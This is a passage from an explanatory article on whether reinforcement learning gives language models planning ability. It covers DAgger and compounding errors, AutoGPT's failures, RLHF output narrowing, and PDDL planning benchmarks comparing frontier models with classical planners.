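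DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the controller drive while the expert supplies the steering he would have chosen at each moment. The program then retrains the controller on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

They also tried Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of its moves. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. The imitator had copied the planner's moves but not its ability to work out new ones. Controllers trained with DAgger learned to get free because they had been stuck during practice.

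DAgger is still imitation, but its training data come from situations the learner gets itself into. RL has the same advantage, since the model trains on its own attempts, and it doesn't need an expert to correct every step. On-policy distillation, described earlier, is closer to DAgger. So a model can learn from its own mistakes without a reward for the final outcome.

Practice helps most when mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. That number is small for a driver who can steer back from the edge of the road, but large for an agent that spends much of its budget on a non-refundable flight on the wrong day, because acting well afterwards doesn't recover the money.

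### Do language models have to drift?

The T² result describes a worst case, and later theory shows when imitators can avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which pretraining also uses. This loss adds up over a whole sequence, so a low value limits how far entire sequences can stray from the expert's. They proved that the imitator's shortfall need not grow with task length if the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the network can represent the expert's behaviour. Longer tasks did not increase the shortfall in their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game. Results were broadly similar but less clear-cut in small language-generation tests.

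If the network can't represent the expert exactly, the problem returns. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token training can then produce text that gets worse as it gets longer. Ross's kart is probably an example of this problem, since his controller was a simple linear formula, which can't fully represent human driving. Large language models are harder to classify. They can represent far more, but an agent on a booking site meets situations that no human author wrote about, and the favourable result covers only tasks like those the expert demonstrated.

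Understanding AI argues that OpenAI's o1 needed RL because a model trained only by imitation would have accumulated errors over long traces. DeepSeek's results, described earlier, count against a strong version of this argument. Its base model got much of the gain in mathematics from imitating R1-Zero's cleaned-up traces, before any RL of its own. Those traces included checking and changes of approach, so imitation seems able to support long reasoning if the examples show how to recover from mistakes.

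### AutoGPT and BabyAGI: the loop on its own

In April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, developers became excited about AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs meant to turn the model into an agent. They prompted GPT-4 to write a to-do list for a goal, such as producing a seven-day meal plan, and then to work through the list one item at a time.

According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable list and sometimes completed individual items. But it often made a small mistake early on, failed to correct it, and became more and more confused. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of moving on to the second. Most users had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

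GPT-4 had already been trained with RLHF, so some RL plus a loop was not enough to make a dependable agent. That training had rewarded replies that people liked rather than finished tasks. Understanding AI suspects that the failures were compounding errors of the kind Ross described. That is plausible, but the programs' own prompts and memory could also have contributed.

Better models made such products practical. StackBlitz, the company behind the app-building tool Bolt.new, tried to build one in early 2024 but found that the available models couldn't write accurate enough code until new ones were released in the middle of that year. Training budgets were shifting towards RL and other stages after pretraining around the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from better pretraining.

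### Google's attempt to look beyond the next reply

Like the Lisbon booking, a conversation can go wrong because the reply that pleases the user most now may not help the conversation continue. *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, May 2023) describes an attempt at Google to fix this in Google Assistant's conversations about animals.

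Separate programs supplied candidate pieces of a reply, such as facts, sounds and quiz questions. A dialogue manager chose among them, and another component joined the chosen pieces into a response. The team trained the manager on stored conversations that crowd workers had rated, using Q-learning, an RL method that estimates how much reward will follow an action over the rest of an episode. If a user turned down the animal of the day, the older manager went back to animal sounds, which pleased users immediately. The RL manager tended to introduce more varied material, such as fun facts.

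Google then tested the RL manager live on a small, random share of users, while others got the existing supervised model. Conversations with the RL manager were 30% longer. Users gave 8% more cooperative replies to its questions, 32% more explicit praise and 18% less explicit criticism. They also said "no" to its suggestions more often, which Cohen and Boutilier attribute to the RL manager taking more risks.

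Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new manager caused the changes. It is weaker evidence that a language model planned, because the RL component chose from a short list of options and wrote none of the text. A manager that scores each option by its long-term value may have learned a good habit, such as ending on a question, without comparing possible futures during the conversation. The RL manager ended 20% more of its turns with questions, which alone would lengthen conversations.

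### Do models get worse at prediction when they learn to act?

One line of research found that assistants, which critics say only predict text, are worse at predicting text than base models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF. On nine collections of text, the RLHF models consistently gave lower probabilities to what people had written, even when the text was chat data. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

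When generating text, the RLHF models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the RLHF model's answers, the most common ten-word phrase for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. When asked to compare Python and JavaScript, the model repeated several long phrases word for word and in the same order in answer after answer. Li and colleagues called these phrases anchor spans and suggested that they act as an implicit blueprint.

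Li and colleagues argue that an agent has to be able to count on its own later actions, whereas a good predictor must allow for everything a person might write next. That would make the trade-off between acting and predicting hard to avoid. But fixed phrases can also come from habit, just as a form letter has the same structure each time without anyone planning it afresh. Li and colleagues could also predict the next few tokens more easily from the RLHF model's internal activity, but they attributed this to its text already being more predictable.

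Later work confirmed the narrowing but suggested that RL was less central to it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier study, estimated how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Fine-tuning and preference training together typically cut this number by a factor of two to five. In one publicly released series of models, supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and RL then reduced it only to 2.17. Base models also narrowed as their text grew longer, and a few words from a small chat model were enough to narrow a large base model's output. Narrowing therefore doesn't show that a model was trained with RL or that it can plan.

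RL with checkable answers can have a similar effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that this training made a base model's original solutions less likely, whether right or wrong.

Training a base model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people's choices in some settings and better in others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and assistant models on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The assistants did better on one-shot games and choices between lotteries. They conclude that the later training pulls predictions towards what people approve of, which matches how people behave in simple cases but not after a history of bluffs and retaliation.

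These studies test prediction of text and of people, but an agent needs to predict the results of its own actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether that ability explains better performance. They trained a chat model with 7 billion weights in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. They rewarded one version for predicting the true result of an action, another for matching a result taken from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin flip. None of these rewards depended on finishing the task.

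| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed per attempt | Steps spent going in circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 24.7% |
| Matching the true result | 57.0% | 37.3% | 3.3% |
| Matching an unrelated result | 27.3% | 34.6% | 2.1% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 1.9% |

The model trained on unrelated results became much worse at predicting but still completed three times as many tasks as before. All three trained versions repeated themselves less, issued fewer commands that failed and compared alternative actions more often. Repetition was a fault that BabyAGI's users would have recognised. A model can evidently become a better agent by repeating itself less, without getting better at predicting the consequences of its actions. However, this was a small model in a simple world, and in a science simulation every version failed more than 98%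 of its attempts.

### Where the contrast fails

Every system in the Lisbon comparison still writes one token at a time. Even the agent's booking is only text until the harness passes it to a website. A chat assistant given the same harness becomes an agent in the ordinary sense, though perhaps a poor one, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

Nearly all chatbots have also had some RL, including ChatGPT from the start, so a comparison between "a chatbot" and "a model trained by RL" usually compares two models trained by RL with different rewards. Only a base model, which few people have talked to, comes close to the plain text generator in the strong claim.

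Companies now also sell reasoning models and agents inside their chat products, including tools that research a question for several minutes and write a report. Someone who asks such a product for help with a weekend in Lisbon may get a quick itinerary, a worked-out budget or a booking, depending on the settings and the tools it can use.

Even a small text generator can hold some information about what it will write later. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) studied a chat model with 3 billion weights at the breaks between paragraphs. They could recover about as much of the next paragraph from the model's internal activity as from that paragraph's first five tokens.

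## Can these models solve planning problems?

The weekend in Lisbon would be a poor test because fares change between attempts, several itineraries may be acceptable, and somebody has to judge the result. Researchers in automated planning, a field that goes back at least to the early 1970s, avoid these difficulties by using problems whose rules they state completely, so that a short program can check whether a plan works. For years language models failed even the easy problems. The best models now solve about as many hard ones as the leading specialised programs, but they need far more computation and have some weaknesses that the totals don't show.

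### How a program checks a plan

Researchers write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true, such as one block being on another, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

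The PDDL version of Blocksworld has a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on one. The last of these actions looks like this, with question marks standing for any two blocks:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
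               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A validator, usually a program called VAL, checks the plan mechanically. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true and goes through the plan one action at a time. If any of an action's preconditions is missing from the list, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it updates the list with the action's effects and moves on. At the end, it checks that every goal is on the list.

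In the three-block puzzle from earlier, C is on A and B is alone on the table. If a plan starts by picking up B, stacking it on C and picking up A, the validator accepts the first two actions and rejects the third, because the hand can pick up only a block with nothing on it and C is still on A. The correct plan has six actions in this notation, because lifting a block and setting it down count as separate actions.

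Programs called planners solve PDDL tasks by searching through possible sequences of actions, and researchers can compare language models with them. Most comparisons use satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts. Optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, is much harder.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about stacking blocks and driving trucks, so they may produce a plausible plan from the words alone. Researchers therefore also test disguised versions of the problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, facts and objects, so "stack" might become "k7qx". The structure stays the same and a planner performs exactly as before, so any drop in a model's score shows how much it relied on the words.

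### PlanBench and the early failures

Subbarao Kambhampati, a prominent sceptic about planning in language models, and his group at Arizona State University built the standard test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). *PlanBench* gave models 600 Blocksworld problems, with one solved example before each. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

Other tests by Valmeekam and colleagues suggest why GPT-4 did badly. Given a sequence of actions and asked how the blocks would end up, it was right only 31.8% of the time, so it could not reliably follow someone else's plan. In another test, the solved example was the same problem it had to solve, with the goals listed in a different order. GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the time, although it only had to copy the answer.

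Larger models helped less than one might expect. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion weights, solved 62.6% of the 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. When the problems used misleading names, no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained what the names meant, although language models normally translate well between two vocabularies. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models were approximately retrieving plans from their training text, and that retrieval alone would never solve planning in general.

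### What changed with o1

The group tested OpenAI's preview of o1 that month, within a week of its release. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a longer paper by the group (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added more kinds of problem.

| Test | Number of problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same, misleading names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same, random names | 600 | 37.3% |
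| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, random names | 200 | 52% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) | 55 | 12.7% |

Earlier models had solved none of the Blocksworld problems with random names, so o1's 37.3% was a real advance. But its results on the easy problems overstated its ability to plan. The larger Blocksworld set kept the ordinary names and needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of the problems o1 solved there needed fewer than 28.

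Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible. In 54 cases it wrote a full plan that could not work, and in the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and also labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

o1-preview also cost more to run, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time. Fast Downward, a free planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in well under a second each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the undisguised ones.

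The group accepted that o1 was a new kind of system, an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever like its predecessors. They guessed that OpenAI had used RL to train it to choose useful reasoning steps. But they judged the gains "not general nor robust". They acknowledged that the preview seemed to have a cap on how much it could reason about each problem, which may have lowered its scores.

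### 360 new problems in eight domains

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the most thorough test since then. The researchers first published their results in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's standard set.

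Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not use a planner or write a program to solve the problem. VAL checked every plan. The three planners were LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. Each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Corrêa and Seipp helped to build Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious motive to favour the language models.

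| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, is the most striking part of the table. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains it, but they did not test this.

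Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is less impressive than it looks. Eleven tasks is a small margin when each task gets a single attempt, and the results differ enormously between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What has to be done | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
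| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
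| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner alone, where repeating a short pattern of actions many times helps. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any of the models did.

The domains also differ in how much planning they need. A simple method solves any Blocksworld task: put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often describes this method. (A later section discusses how far such text shows the way a model found its plan.) Following the method with dozens of blocks requires very accurate tracking of their positions but little foresight. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes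 but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for every layout. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved about half.

Random names did not always hide the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. The drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains if the model depended on recognition, so remembered domains can't explain most of its success. The random names did make the tasks harder, because the model wrote much longer reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

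### How the sceptics' objections stand

These results address some of the objections from 2024 better than others. Disguising the names in Blocksworld problems lowered o1-preview's score by more than three-fifths. In the newer test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by only 6% when names were disguised, but GPT-5's fell by 26% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore depends very little on the words used, while the other two still depend on them considerably.

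Earlier models struggled with plans of 20 to 40 steps, but newer ones can write much longer plans. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift domain. A single error makes a whole plan invalid, so plans this long require far more accuracy than earlier models had.

The objections about computing resources and guarantees still hold, and Corrêa and colleagues raise both themselves. When classical planners succeed, they usually take seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. A validator can catch a bad plan, but nothing guarantees that a model will find a good one when it exists. The paper's tests also leave out problems that involve durations or quantities, and optimal planning, where the researchers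 say classical planners keep a decisive advantage.

The new benchmark doesn't address impossible problems, because it counts valid plans and gives no credit for recognising that none exists.

Kambhampati's deeper argument was that retrieval alone can't solve planning problems. A high score from a model that reasons at length is consistent with that argument, and his group had already put o1 in a different category. The results therefore refute the slogan that language models can't plan, but they don't show that the original diagnosis of GPT-4 was wrong. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question is now "settling". The evidence supports them for problems where the rules are stated and any valid plan is acceptable, but it doesn't address Sutton's objection.

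### How close are the plans to the shortest possible?

A valid plan can be very wasteful. Putting every block on the table solves a Blocksworld task even when moving two blocks would have been enough. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gemini 3 Pro avoids such waste. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model.

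They built Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Most of the problems start with many towers and ask for a new tower made from a few goal blocks, with no more than one goal block in any starting tower. Every block on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions, and every goal block except the lowest then takes two more. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b, the shortest plan has

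C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions, where the sum runs over the blocks in T. In one of their problems, the model has to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. The task file lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to work out which block is on which before it can do anything else.

| Set of problems | What grows | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
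|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of the towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The paper's summary says the model tracks the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". That fits the valid plans in the High Towers and Grand Challenge sets, which were all as short as possible, but not the results as a whole, because the model produced a valid plan for only 61 of the 174 problems. The text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, which doesn't match the counts of 14 out of 43 and 18 out of 50.

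In the Grand Challenge set, the model solved all of the 15 easiest problems, which needed up to 422 actions, but only one of the 18 harder ones. It found the shortest plan for every problem it solved. One of its failures was a Harvest problem that needed 1,614 actions, for which it returned a plan with 16.

When a tower contains one goal block, the shortest plan clears only the blocks in the way. When it contains two, the shortest plan depends on how they interfere with each other, and may involve moving the upper one straight onto the new tower when its turn comes. Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan for only 5 of the 50 problems with two goal blocks in a tower, and its other valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. It seems to have learned an efficient routine for separate subproblems but to use a wasteful one when they interact.

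Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, where the model detaches and attaches nodes instead of moving blocks. It solved about as many problems in this form, with 14 in High Towers, 13 in Harvest and 14 in the Grand Challenge. This is consistent with the small effect that random names had on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their comparison with planners is weak because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. The paper also credits earlier models with solving Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks and producing plans of up to 1,194 steps. In the revised paper by Corrêa and colleagues, 477 blocks is the size of the largest task, and 1,194 steps is the length of the longest plan that LAMA found.

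### Is planning one ability or two?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can be good at following a problem's rules but bad at seeing which states are out of reach. It used 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that divides planning into eight smaller tasks. Some questions ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts are landmarks, meaning facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block puzzle, "A is clear" is a landmark because nobody can lift A until C is off it.

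The models came from three families with freely available weights, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, and had up to 27 billion weights. They answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files. Huang and colleagues then analysed the pattern of right and wrong answers with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the version that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

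P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is one of the model's two abilities, each b is how much of that ability the question requires, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the model answers correctly only 9% of the time.

This version scored better than one with a single ability on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity (20,978 against 21,245, where lower is better). A version with two abilities that could compensate for each other scored worse than both, at 23,033. A version with four abilities predicted unseen answers very slightly better than one with two, but needed twice as many parameters.

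Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers possible actions and their immediate effects, improved with larger models and with written reasoning. Structural enumeration, which covers what can and can't be reached across all possible states, hardly improved with either. When asked whether an action could ever become possible, the models were right only 3% of the time if they had to produce their own answer. They scored 63% on yes-or-no versions of these questions, where guessing would score 50%.

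An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. When they gave the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model a complete and correct list of reachable states, its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When they asked it to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly. A falsified list also made it do much worse, whereas irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. But the correct list did not help with landmarks, where accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%, so missing information about reachable states can't be the whole problem.

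This does not refute the competition results, because the models are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 and the questions test parts of planning instead of asking for a plan. Finding one route to a goal is enough to prove that the goal is reachable, but proving that it is unreachable means ruling out every route, which o1-preview failed to do on the impossible problems. A model could therefore be good at producing plans but bad at recognising when no plan exists. Whether the largest models have this weakness is an open question, and it matters for agents because they often receive impossible requests.

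### Pairing a model with a checker or a planner

Kambhampati's group has long argued that language models should propose plans while other software guarantees that they are correct. In the simplest arrangement, a validator checks each plan and sends its criticism back to the model. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with o1-preview on the 110 longer Blocksworld problems. Its success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. In Sokoban, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The model still had to find the plans, so the result suggests many of o1's failures were errors it could correct once a reliable program pointed them out. Some of the gain must also come from having several attempts.

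Another approach leaves the planning to separate planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a request in ordinary English and writes the PDDL files. A planner such as Fast Downward then tries to solve them. If something goes wrong, the language model is prompted to repair the files using the error messages, for up to four rounds. A last step translates the finished plan back into English.

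They compared each model with and without this machinery on four kinds of PlanBench problem, with 50 problems of each kind and three runs:

| Problem | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
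| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but not Gemini 3 Flash's, which had little room for improvement. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, which is odd because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same problems without help. The settings that control how much a model reasons before answering may have made a large difference, so these figures are a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 can do.

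The scoring is also uncertain, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched the reference solution. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same results three times, the success rate on one task varied by as much as 12 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain a jump from 7% to 100%, but it is larger than most of the other differences between the two arrangements. The planner made no clear difference to either model on calendar, meeting and trip tasks, which mainly require fitting things around constraints.

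On a hard version of Sokoban with long corridors, the planner helped OpenAI's models and harmed Google's. GPT-5-mini rose from about 13% to 34% and GPT-5 from 34% to 40%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%. A planner solves the problem described in its files, so if the model translates the request wrongly, the planner can return a correct plan for a different puzzle. A model that could have solved the original puzzle by itself then does better without the planner.

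## Is reinforcement learning the cause of the planning ability?

GPT-5 solved about ten times as many of the competition tasks as GPT-4.1. RL may explain the difference, but the two models may also differ in size, pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. GPT-5 also writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, in which it can track dozens of blocks and correct itself. OpenAI has not published enough about either model for outsiders to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

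Comparing the same model before and after RL, under equal conditions, would remove these differences. Another copy of the model should get the same amount of extra training by imitating correct solutions, because any extra training might help, with or without rewards. Knowing what was in the pretraining text also helps, since otherwise nobody can tell whether RL taught the model something new or brought out something it had already learned from that text.

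DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment meets part of this standard, since it compared the same model before and after RL. But it did not control the pretraining text, and it tested mathematics rather than planning. Researchers who want tighter control usually train small models from scratch.

### Planning as finding a route

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path through a network of points. In Blocksworld, each point would be an arrangement of the blocks, and links would join arrangements one legal move apart. The model receives a start and a goal and must write out the points on a route between them.

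Their mathematics assumes that the model picks each next point by looking only at the goal and its present position. The trained models' internal attention roughly fitted this assumption. Under it, a model that imitates example routes as well as possible ends up with these probabilities:

P(next is k, given goal i and position j) = N(i, j, k) / Σₘ N(i, j, m)

N(i, j, k) is the number of times the examples moved from j to k on the way to i, and the sum runs over every possible next point m. The model has learned how often moves occurred together. If the examples never passed through j on the way to i, every count in the formula is zero, and imitation doesn't determine which point the model chooses next.

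Suppose one training example goes from A through B to C, and another goes from B through C to D. Anyone who understands the map can get from A to D. But no example heading for D passed through A, so training doesn't teach the model the right first step. The model would have to join two routes that appeared only in separate examples, which is a large part of what planning requires.

RL changes which examples the model learns from. Wang and colleagues prove that if a correct route earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the policy-gradient loss at each training step equals the imitation loss on the correct routes the model has just written. RL adds exploration, in which the model tries routes and finds some new correct ones, which become examples for the next step. The proof leaves out the baseline that lets methods such as GRPO also make wrong answers less likely.

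The experiment used a random network of 100 points and a one-layer language model. About a fifth of the start-and-goal pairs were available for training. After a first round of imitation, one copy of the model continued to train on the same example routes, while others were trained by policy gradient, an RL method. This comparison therefore has the imitation control that the GPT comparison lacks. On pairs that none of the copies had seen, accuracy fell steadily with more imitation and rose with RL.

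Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the RL copy reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but gradually lost variety, until it wrote only one route for each pair. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then began to fall.

Chance alone can cause this loss of variety. Suppose two next steps are equally good and the model takes each half the time. In a batch of ten attempts, it may take the first step six times. All ten attempts succeed, so the update makes the first step slightly more likely, and the next batch will probably contain more of it. Both steps earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model back towards an even split. Wang and colleagues prove that once wrong steps have disappeared, the expected distance from an even spread over the good steps never shrinks.

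A penalty for drifting (the KL term described earlier) preserves variety but also limits learning. At the point where training settles, every step that the model still uses has a probability proportional to

q₀(k) · exp(p(k)/λ)

where q₀(k) is the starting model's probability for step k, p(k) is the chance that the step belongs to a valid route, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take λ = 0.5 and a starting model that gives 1% to the only good step and 99% to a useless one. The good step gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises it to only 7%. With a better starting model, the same penalty would do much less harm.

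Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, the method behind Google's animal conversations. When they rewarded each step for reaching the goal and penalised illegal moves, its outputs stayed varied and it did better than policy gradient on unseen pairs. When they rewarded only the finished route, accuracy fell to almost zero. The successful version needs a checker that recognises every illegal move, which is easy to supply for a map or a set of blocks but hard for most agent work.

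The Blocksworld test used four blocks, which can be arranged in 73 ways, and 50,000 example routes between arrangements. It measured how well the model's weights had stored which arrangements are one move apart. It can't show whether the model could solve new problems, because all pairs of arrangements appeared in training. Imitation missed some of the rarer moves even though every move appeared in the examples. Policy gradient learned more of them, and Q-learning learned nearly all.

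In this small world, RL improved planning by producing examples that the original collection lacked. This suggests that other ways of collecting a model's successes should also work. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes repeated rounds of fine-tuning a model on selected outputs from its previous version. Later versions found much longer plans than the first. The training step was ordinary imitation, but keeping good plans and discarding bad ones has the same effect as a reward of 1 or 0. So planning can improve without an explicit RL algorithm, though the process still involves repeatedly trying plans and selecting the good ones.

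### What repeated attempts can reveal

The dispute over whether RL adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones, making a model more likely to use them, turns largely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a test is the average over its problems.

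In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 49% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model looks six times better. From 14 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead because it can still solve both problems. RL therefore appears to have added ability if you look only at the first row, and to have removed it if you look only at the last.

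Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* RL raised scores for a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models matched or outscored the RL models. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's answers, and concluded that models trained with current RL mostly stay within what their base models can already do.

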